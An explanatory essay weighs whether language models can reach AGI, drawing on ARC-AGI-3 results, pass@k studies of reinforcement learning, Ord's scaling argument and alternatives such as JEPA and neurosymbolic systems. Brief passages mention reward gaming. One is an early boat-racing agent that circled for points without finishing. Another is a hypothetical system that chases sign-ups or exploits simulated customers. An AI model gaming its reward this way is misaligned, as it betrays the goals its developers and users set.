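In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The games require only basic ideas about the world, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can learn every skill people can learn, and just as efficiently. ARC Prize therefore also compares how many actions models and people take.

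At launch, the best language model scored 0.3%. Eight months later, one scored 100%.

| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March | 0.3% | |
| GPT-5.5, spring | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
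| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from The Decoder. The latest standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the latest best scores come from ARC Prize's results page.

The gap between the columns is mostly due to memory. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the official setup because, as The Decoder explains, the software discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping that reasoning and summarizing older material instead of cutting it off. For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize compared a setup in which the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep with one that preserved its reasoning. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 38.6% with notes and 98.4% with preserved reasoning, and the second setup cost less than half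 as much. The weights were the same, so the model could learn the games but was much worse at writing down what it would need later. That supports the diagnosis in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, and Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that models are getting better at taking such notes.

Software built around a model can help too. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs offline on a single graphics processor. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which it can still consult after its context window fills up. Without any training on the test games, it scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the winning score on the contest's private test was 72.56%. He also reports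 that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers with a system that lets a model use code to search a full record of its actions.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With its weights frozen, it wrote the rules of each game as logical statements, invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, and used that shorthand to plan. This counts somewhat against Byrnes's picture of a model that reads its own notes as if for the first time and can't understand them.

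But the rules of a game are few, and they combine ideas that the model already has. Byrnes answered a similar challenge, about programming tasks that take a person eight hours, by saying that someone who had read code day and night for a hundred years could do them by recombining what they knew, without learning anything new. By that standard, the games probably require no real learning either. They make the same demands as real-world tasks, including novelty, ambiguity and adaptation, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says, but only for the length of a game. What a player learns in one game is not the foundation for a hundred others. According to Faisal, the planned successor, ARC-AGI-4, will come closer to Byrnes's question by including tasks that require new ideas.

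### Notes, weight updates or a different algorithm

If notes and long inputs are enough for continued learning, a model with fixed weights should keep getting better at a job for months without people repairing its notes. The ARC-AGI-3 scores make this fairly plausible for work that uses familiar concepts, which is probably most paid work. If so, language models could reach AGI by Legg's standard without any change in how they learn.

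They may instead need weight updates, for example from nightly training on the day's work. Byrnes would then be right that frozen models can't imitate long-term learning. But language models would not have been a detour, since nightly training on top of pretraining is an improvement to them, not a new paradigm.

A different learning algorithm, such as the one Byrnes expects in brain-like AGI, becomes necessary if weight updates preserve knowledge but the model can't build on it, so that people have to supply every new concept. The linear algebra experiment could help tell these cases apart. If a model mastered the subject from textbooks and its own notes, it wouldn't need weight updates, at least for learning of that depth. If it mastered the subject only after training on problems it had worked through itself, it would need them. If it still couldn't get beyond the textbooks after that training,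 the case for a different algorithm would be much stronger. A laboratory could run a small version cheaply by filtering the training data, but a small model might fail just because of its size, so a convincing negative result would require training a large, very expensive model without linear algebra.

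## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond what they imitated?

AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player because its reinforcement learning did not depend on what people already knew about Go. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can do the same for language models. If it only draws out abilities that a model already has after pretraining, then human writing limits what the model can do, however long developers train it. That limit would still be high, since nobody has mastered more than a small fraction of what a model has read. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, language models could surpass human experts wherever developers have a reliable measure of success to reward.

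### Counting attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

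A hypothetical test has two problems. A base model, which has only been pretrained, solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 6% to 45%, a large improvement for users. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has an average 93% chance of solving a problem at least once, and the trained model only 50%.

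In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in almost all their tests. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with RLVR-trained versions of the same models, using six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Programming tasks and questions about images gave similar results. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

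Enough guesses will eventually produce a right answer by luck, so the researchers also read the base model's reasoning. Of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. The researchers then measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that these resembled the answers it was already most likely to write. This second check used only two competition problems, so it deserves less weight.

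By contrast, training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, raised the results at every k. So a network of that size could learn to solve more problems than it had through trial and error, and it did so by imitating another model.

Yue and colleagues suspect that current methods explore too little, and they leave open whether much more training would let the trained models catch up at large k. The base models' lead is also of limited practical use. When a program can check answers, 128 attempts that include a correct one are nearly as good as a single correct answer, but a patient who asks a medical question 128 times has no such program to pick out the correct answer.

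### Problems the base model never solves

A fairer test of whether reinforcement learning can create an ability starts with a model that lacks it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes such a test, using a family of artificial puzzles that call for unfamiliar strategies. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that had already had some training after pretraining, made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. All 12,800 attempts failed, which suggests an average success rate below about one in 4,000. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles from the family, the model solved all 100.

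A model learns nothing from ordinary RLVR when all its answers fail, so the researchers trained it in stages and gave partial credit first. The result is best described as a new ability, but it is a narrow one, and people had to arrange the steps that led to it. *RL Grokking Recipe* also cites an earlier method, ProRL, in which prolonged training widened what a model could do on letter puzzles it had initially done badly on.

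Results in ordinary mathematics are less encouraging. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts and measures how many a trained model can solve in the same number of attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved only a modest share. Versions of Qwen3 that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning did better, much as Yue and colleagues would have expected.

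*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning but answered correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This is only weak support for the ceiling, because problems on which the base model already succeeded in 23.5% of its attempts are a poor place to look for new abilities. In the study's other, more informative experiment, short training mostly taught the model to put its answers in the expected format, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when marking ignored the format.

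All these experiments use small models and fairly short problems, and the length of the problem matters a great deal. In the earlier 200-step task that a single mistake ruins, a base model with 90% accuracy per step would complete about one attempt in 1.4 billion. If reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 99%, it would complete 13% of its attempts. The model would then sometimes complete a task it had almost never completed before, even though training had only made a likely action likelier at each step, and a sceptic could truthfully say that the base model was already capable of each one.

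This is probably the best way to reconcile the small studies with the 2026 results in mathematics and software. A solution that turns up once in a billion attempts is out of reach in practice, so making steps more reliable can take a model well past anything it could previously do. It therefore hardly matters that nobody outside the companies knows what the base model behind the Navier–Stokes agents could have done with a billion attempts. But greater reliability doesn't supply a step that the model never takes, such as using a concept nobody has thought of, and the evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities of that kind still comes mostly from puzzles.

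### Ord's calculation

Even if reinforcement learning can create abilities, it may be too expensive to take models very far. Toby Ord made this argument in October 2025, starting from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model.

The charts show o1's score on AIME, the high-school competition, against two kinds of computation. A hundredfold increase in the computation used to answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the computation. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning computation raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate quite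 well.

By this rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning has about the same effect as tripling the reasoning per answer (the square root of ten is 3.2). Ord then compared both with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining computation by about 100. Other researchers had estimated that such a step has the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in reasoning, so a developer would need 1,000², or a million, times as much reinforcement learning to match it.

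Developers still benefited from scaling up reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. Ten times as much adds 10%, and another tenfold increase adds 100%, doubling the total cost. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 had reached the point where reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining, and Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over.

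He also argued that most of the original jump from base models to reasoning models came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example, and that the improvement at a fixed length was fairly small. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds little intelligence goes too far. A base model given 30 times the space to reason doesn't use it well. Learning to work on a problem for an hour, notice a dead end and go back is an ability, and Ord grants that reinforcement learning unlocked it. Developers can also reduce the computation that long reasoning takes by training a model to copy its own best work, as they did with AlphaGo Zero and R1. The model can then do quickly part of what it used to work out slowly.

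The calculation also assumes that methods stay the same, but in Go they improved. Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, David Wu's open-source program, cut the computation needed to train a very strong player from scratch 40-fold. On Ord's curve for language models, a similar saving would be worth about a sixfold increase in reasoning. Yue and colleagues' results show less sign of such savings. For all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, pass@1 on new problems was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

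Later events have only partly supported Ord's view. He thought the scaling of pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining appears to have sped up again in 2026. He also expected developers to rely increasingly on computation at the time of use, and the Navier–Stokes run fits that well. It is hard to check whether the slope is still the same, because companies often keep training curves like o1's confidential.

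### Are current models still imitators?

Byrnes thinks language models are "predominantly powered by imitation learning", though he isn't firmly committed to this view and doesn't define "predominantly". His evidence is research like that of Yue and colleagues, and the finding that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

A critic asked why Byrnes wrote about language models as though they were trained only to imitate, when the ones people use have also been trained with reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted he had been a bit sloppy and separated his claim about imitation from his argument about continual learning, which would hold even if he were wrong about imitation.

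The evidence about data supports him only weakly here, because it concerns pretraining and can't show how much reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The best evidence against him comes from agents trained with reinforcement learning. People publish finished programs and proofs, but seldom a full record of the commands they typed, the errors that came back and what they tried next. An agent that can work through such steps for hours must have learned much of that skill from practice. It also counts against him that R1-Zero improved without demonstrations, and that o1 and o3 outperformed GPT-4o at nearly the same pretraining loss.

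But R1-Zero would have scored nothing without pretraining, so there is no single answer to which stage "powers" a model. Byrnes's claim seems right about the concepts and facts a model uses, which come overwhelmingly from people, but wrong about persistence and error correction, which account for much of the difference between GPT-3 and an agent that can port half a million lines of code.

### Will reinforcement learning discard imitation?

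Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, expects imitation to be a temporary aid. Writing soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Hoogland described a pattern in which developers use human examples to get reinforcement learning working and later find they can do without them. AlphaGo learned from human games, and then AlphaZero learned without any and was stronger. In Minecraft, programs that had studied human play did reasonably well, and then DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds without human examples. Theorem provers learned from human proofs, and then DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used AlphaZero's method, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hoogland's last example starts with pretraining a language model on all human data and ends with "Then...", leaving the next step unstated.

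The argument is that a planner able to find better plans than people do gains almost nothing from knowing the conventional ones. Hoogland thought that safety researchers had moved too far from treating AlphaZero as a guide to future AI, and that they would regret it.

Only the Go example shows a program learning without substantial human help. A commenter who checked the DreamerV3 paper found that the program received a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, and that the researchers had made blocks easier to break. Another commenter put its success rate at 0.4% of episodes. AlphaProof generated its own proofs and disproofs to learn from, as Hoogland stressed in reply, but it began with a pretrained language model and practiced on problems written by people. The commenter who raised this thought AlphaProof was closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero, which seems right.

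A system can learn without human examples only if it earns some reward while it is still incompetent, can easily try again, and can't cheat the scoring.

| Task | Reward for a beginner | Cost of another try | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Wins half its games against an equal | Very low | The rules |
| Minecraft | Frequent, if milestones earn points | Low | The game, plus the chosen milestones |
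| Formal proof | Very rare for hard theorems | Low | A proof checker |
| Running a company | Rare and late | Years and real money | Customers, courts and competitors |

A language model with random weights fails the first condition badly. If it chooses among 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token sentence is 1 in 10⁵⁰. Partial credit helps, as in the puzzle experiment, but someone has to know what counts as progress. A founder often doesn't know that until years later. Rewarding an early sign of success, such as the number of people who sign up, may lead the system to pursue sign-ups at the expense of the company's success.

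A developer might use a language model to simulate customers, so that a new system could practice selling to them millions of times. But the simulator itself imitates people, and the new system could learn to exploit mistakes in the imitation, for instance by finding a phrase that makes every simulated customer buy.

A program can learn to play Go well through self-play, but it could not learn English or Portuguese tax law that way. A system that works with people has to learn these things from people, either from text or by dealing with them directly. Reinforcement learning could therefore replace human examples of how to solve a problem long before it replaces human data about the world. This weaker version of Hoogland's prediction is quite plausible for mathematics and programming. Developers of language models still begin with pretraining.

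### What made move 37 possible

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, said in October 2026 that today's AI lacks the ability behind the program's most famous move. 新浪科技's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a report on the Chinese site Sina, gives the source as his essay in MIT Technology Review. ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a Japanese abstract under his byline, links to the essay, *Don't be fooled, LLMs don't reason*.

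Graepel objects to the popular story that move 37 was a flash of machine intuition, because the search chose the move even though the policy network gave it odds of only one in 10,000. He compares the network to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and the search to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He regards a language model as an extremely well-trained System 1 that predicts tokens for longer when it writes out its reasoning, but has no separate mechanism to weigh the alternatives.

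He says language models lack an explicit record of what they currently believe and doubt, a separation between knowledge and the process that uses it, and honest explanations, since they often make up their reasons afterwards. Yann LeCun praised the essay and added that real reasoning has to involve search.

By the standard of pass@k, though, move 37 was already within reach of AlphaGo's imitation network. The network gave the move a probability of one in 10,000, so 10,000 samples from it would have about a 63% chance of including the move at least once. But the network couldn't identify the move as a good one. AlphaGo's search could, partly because it relied on the value network. So Graepel's example also shows that it means little to say an ability was "already there".

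When a checker is available, language models can do a search comparable to the one used in Go. Thousands of agents try unlikely approaches and a proof checker confirms which ones work, though most of this search takes place outside any single model. Search is much harder when the work is unfinished or nobody can check it, because the model then needs a reliable estimate of how promising an idea is, which the value network provided for Go.

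Graepel's doubts about written reasoning have some independent support. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to audit a medical diagnosis by reading the model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the models don't reason, since most of the lines of play that AlphaGo searched didn't change its move either.

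David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that Graepel's three complaints apply equally to people, and asked whether he himself could reason by that standard. Graepel answered that people reason poorly on their own, better with pen and paper, and well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud said that, in that case, giving language models similar tools ought to be enough, and wondered whether Graepel was planning to do that.

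Graepel has left DeepMind and now has a commercial interest in the argument. Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, reports that his London company, Metis Reasoning, is said to be raising a large round of venture capital. As 新浪科技 summarizes the proposal, the system would keep an explicit record of what is established, uncertain or ruled out, much as AlphaGo kept its search tree. Language models would propose the next step, and an independent judge would score each step by how much uncertainty it removed.

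Another critic told Graepel that language models were already too good at too many things for his claim to matter. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that they didn't yet meet these standards, but blamed current reinforcement learning rather than the design of language models. Graepel's own plan is compatible with that explanation. If his judge works, developers could use its scores as rewards in training, and most of the system's knowledge would still come from a language model's pretraining.

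## What might replace language models, and how far have the alternatives come?

Graepel would keep language models and add a judge. Other researchers want to change much more, and several have left large AI companies to try. Some want systems that predict abstract states of the world instead of words, and others want systems that learn only from their own experience. A third group hopes to copy the brain's learning algorithm, and a fourth wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules. Any of these approaches could replace language models or, like reinforcement learning, become part of them.

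### Predicting abstract states

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025, still considered language models a dead end in July 2026. His best-known argument compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount used to train a language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million). DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens come to roughly the same amount, and a person would need nearly 200,000 years to read them. But one moment of vision looks much like the next, so most of the child's bytes carry little new information. Children born blind also learn to reason perfectly well. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) calls language models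 "far more grounded than critics expected".

LeCun also objects to predicting raw data. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move, although a driver only needs to know that the tree will stay where it is. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. One network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called its state. Another, the predictor, takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Training reduces

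(predicted next state − actual next state)²

added up over all the numbers in the list. Unpredictable details such as the leaves would only increase this error, so the encoder learns to leave them out. Unfortunately, the error also falls to zero if the encoder gives every image the same numbers, which makes the predictions perfect and useless. Researchers have to prevent this collapse, for example by requiring the states to spread out evenly in all directions.

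To plan, a robot receives a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a state. The predictor estimates where many possible sequences of actions would lead, and the robot starts on the one that ends closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Meta reported that robot arms controlled by the model picked up and placed new objects in unfamiliar surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts.

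Earlier JEPAs usually learned to see and predict before a method of choosing actions was added. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a system that learns to do all three together. It succeeded at 89.7% of tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and at 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 10.9%. It also planned 32 times faster. When it copies demonstrations instead of planning, it is competitive with established methods but not clearly better.

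JEPA Dots, from the Chinese company Zhicheng AI with researchers at Tsinghua and Stanford, adds instructions in words. 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) notes that picking up a red cup has the same effect whether the user asked for the red cup or a blue one, but if the model includes the wording in its representation of the scene, the wording can change the predicted effect. JEPA Dots therefore uses the instruction only to choose actions. With 39.1 million parameters, it completed 84.9% of attempts at 40 tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark, against 78.7% and 82.8% for two other small models. It had trained on all 40 tasks, though, and OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, had already reached 97.1% on LIBERO in 2025.

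These results make JEPA a promising way to build small, fast robot controllers. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes for much more. Transformer explains that such models could in theory simulate cause and effect outside the physical world too, which would let an agent break a goal like entering a new market into steps. So far, such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the idea of predicting abstract states but showed that current models are brittle. It is hard to tell whether AMI Labs has got further. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, describes the company as a leading example of secrecy in the field.

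Many other "world models" are closely related to language models. *Atlas* (2026), from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, is a transformer pretrained on text, images, video and 3D scenes, and the company says it improves with more training computation. It generates video, which LeCun's design avoids. Such models need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and start-ups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose models were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

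JEPA Dots already uses a small text model with frozen weights to process its instructions. A large language model could similarly pass goals to a JEPA, which would handle movement. To replace language models, a JEPA would have to learn from video and action most of what language models now learn from text, including how people run companies and prove theorems.

### Learning from experience alone

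Richard Sutton argues that an intelligent system has to learn what will happen next, whereas language models learn what a person would say next. A model that predicts a café will lose few customers by raising its prices normally never receives data on how many left. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's current view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and that synthetic data is "a big mistake". He and Javed base this on their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so everything an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep correcting.

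Silver and Sutton set out an alternative in their 2025 essay on the "Era of Experience". Their agents would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting years, and their rewards would come from measured consequences instead of human opinions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. The essay adds that a system trained to imitate human reasoning inherits human mistakes. Five thousand years ago such a system might have explained the physical world through spirits, and 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People got beyond those ideas by making predictions and seeing them fail. (Measured rewards bring mistakes of their own. An early OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.)

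In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab with Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. One of the lab's starting points is continual backprop, a method from Sutton's earlier research in Alberta. His group found that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things. In a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backprop prevented this decline by repeatedly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. Sutton and Javed say the ideas behind it also make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". This claim is bolder, because resetting units makes room for new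 knowledge but doesn't stop training from overwriting the old.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports a valuation of $5 billion. One of the new "cofounders", Junhyuk Oh, led research at DeepMind in which a computer search discovered a new update rule for reinforcement learning that outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games. This result and AlphaZero are among the best so far for learning without human examples, and both come from games. Ineffable has no product yet and probably won't have one for quite some time.

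Experience is harder to gather outside games. Transformer's writer learned to drive as a teenager in 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven over 200 million real miles, more than 130,000 times as many, as well as billions of simulated ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since Waymo's cars have to be much safer than a teenager's, and the teenager had already spent years learning how objects and people move. But a system that starts without human data would also lack that earlier learning.

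Sutton's hypothesis also gives reason to doubt that Silver's record will carry over to the real world. AlphaZero relied on a perfect simulator. If no simulator can capture the real world, a successor will have to get much of its experience in the real world.

Most of this program could be added to language models, as reinforcement learning already has been. An agent with a reward based on heart rate could still be trained on medical textbooks first. The exception is the refusal to use human data, which is also the hardest part to justify. It worked in Go, where the rules fully define the game, but no set of rules contains all medical knowledge.

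### Copying the brain's learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects AGI to come from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He offers the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that such a core exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns vision, language, movement and everything else.

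He adds that the brain's design has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so genes can't specify each connection and must instead specify how the brain grows and learns. Evolution also changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us, yet humans have used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets.

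Byrnes thinks that if someone wrote such an algorithm, it would not need to be adapted to particular jobs. It would learn a job by doing it, like his restaurant owner, even if the job was to operate an unfamiliar robot.

Brain-like AGI has no benchmark results, because nobody has built it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes concludes that an important algorithm has yet to be discovered, but this could also mean that the cortex is not simple.

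Byrnes argues that a much better method could exist even though no one has found it yet, despite how profitable it would be. He concedes that such late discoveries are rare but points to wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite a $1 million prize. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge has since proved it with the help of Claude, a language model. The example still supports Byrnes's point, since a proof existed and people failed to find it for 167 years.

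The genome argument shows only that the brain's starting design is much smaller than what an adult knows. A 750-megabyte design can still be a very complicated program, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training rule takes up one line. The comparison with chimpanzees is also ambiguous. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a believer in scaling could argue that evolution produced science by enlarging an existing design. People also needed thousands of years of accumulated language and culture to develop science, and language models start with the written part of that.

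Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organization Convergent Research, told Transformer that evolved biases may make people better at learning only "the things that are relevant in the human world", rather than at learning in general. Minutes after birth, for instance, babies already prefer blobs arranged like a smiling face to other patterns. In Byrnes's wider theory, older parts of the brain supply such innate reactions and steer what the cortex learns. A system that copied only the cortex might therefore learn much more slowly than a child, because nothing would direct its attention to what is worth learning.

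Of the four proposals, this is the most clearly a replacement for language models, because the system wouldn't depend on pretraining on text, even if its builders included some.

### Joining neural networks to rules

Before neural networks became the main approach, most AI researchers wrote rules for programs to follow. In the 1970s, for example, researchers questioned doctors about bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements. People could follow every step of such a program's reasoning, but it contained only the knowledge that the doctors had put into words. Neurosymbolic systems combine rules or programs of this kind with neural networks.

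Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit variables. In one of his early experiments, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it returned 1110. The weights for the last digit had learned only to produce 0, whereas a rule with a variable, such as "output = input", works for any number.

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data but always has holes. He believes that people invent ideas such as number or entropy by continually revising a graph of linked concepts, and that a model with fixed weights can't do this. His company, Unreasonable Labs, links language models to a symbolic procedure meant to revise such a graph. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and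 light, and the company says its system successfully designed a lattice of layered scales, like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a design they thought looked similar. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so neither answer shows that a system can invent a new concept.

In Chollet's more precise design, a solution is a short program made from simpler ones. Researchers who try this on his puzzles typically start with 100 to 200 basic operations. With 150 operations, there are 150¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²¹, programs of ten steps, far too many to test. If a neural network could narrow each step to three good candidates, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, programs would remain. AlphaGo's policy network narrowed its search in much the same way. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes how the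 system would also save useful pieces of its solutions in a growing library, so that later problems need fewer steps.

The best test of these ideas is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of how one colored grid changes into another and must work out the rule. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, and 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with the previous year's winning neural system. A neural network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard.

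Systems built around language models did far better. Frieder reports 87.22% for a system in which several copies of an open language model write, test and revise programs. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Chollet was right that searching for programs is a good idea, but language models turned out to be very good at the search.

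Language models have absorbed this proposal more fully than the others. A model that would make Marcus's copying mistake can avoid it by writing a one-line program. The Navier–Stokes agents relied on a symbolic proof checker, and ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra writing its own rules for unfamiliar games. Marcus can fairly say that symbols were needed, but the models learned to use them through pretraining and reinforcement learning, without anyone having to build a graph of concepts into the network. Cao could still be right that the models only recombine concepts they already have, and no result from Unreasonable Labs settles that yet.

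### Did language models delay AGI?

In June 2024, Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had caused the leading companies to stop publishing their research, and that language models had then "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He added that progress had been faster in 2015 or 2016, with a thousand times fewer people, because they were exploring more directions. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper gave no technical details, although open publication had led to the transformer.

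The size of the estimate is hard to defend. When Chollet made it, GPT-3 was four years old and ChatGPT less than two. Even if all other research had stopped when GPT-3 appeared, only four years would have been lost by then, so part of the delay he estimated had yet to happen. His own figure for the growth of the field also weakens the estimate. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and 99% of them went into language models, the remaining 1% would still be ten times the size of the whole field in 2015.

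AI companies did keep some research secret, but one of the most important recent ideas didn't stay secret for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and DeepSeek published a working one four months later. The ARC Prize has also made research more open by requiring winning entries to be open source.

The boom also paid for some of the competition.

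| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | $3 billion |
| AMI Labs | JEPA | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Generative world models | $1 billion in 2026 |
| Odyssey | Generative world models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic | $13.5 million |

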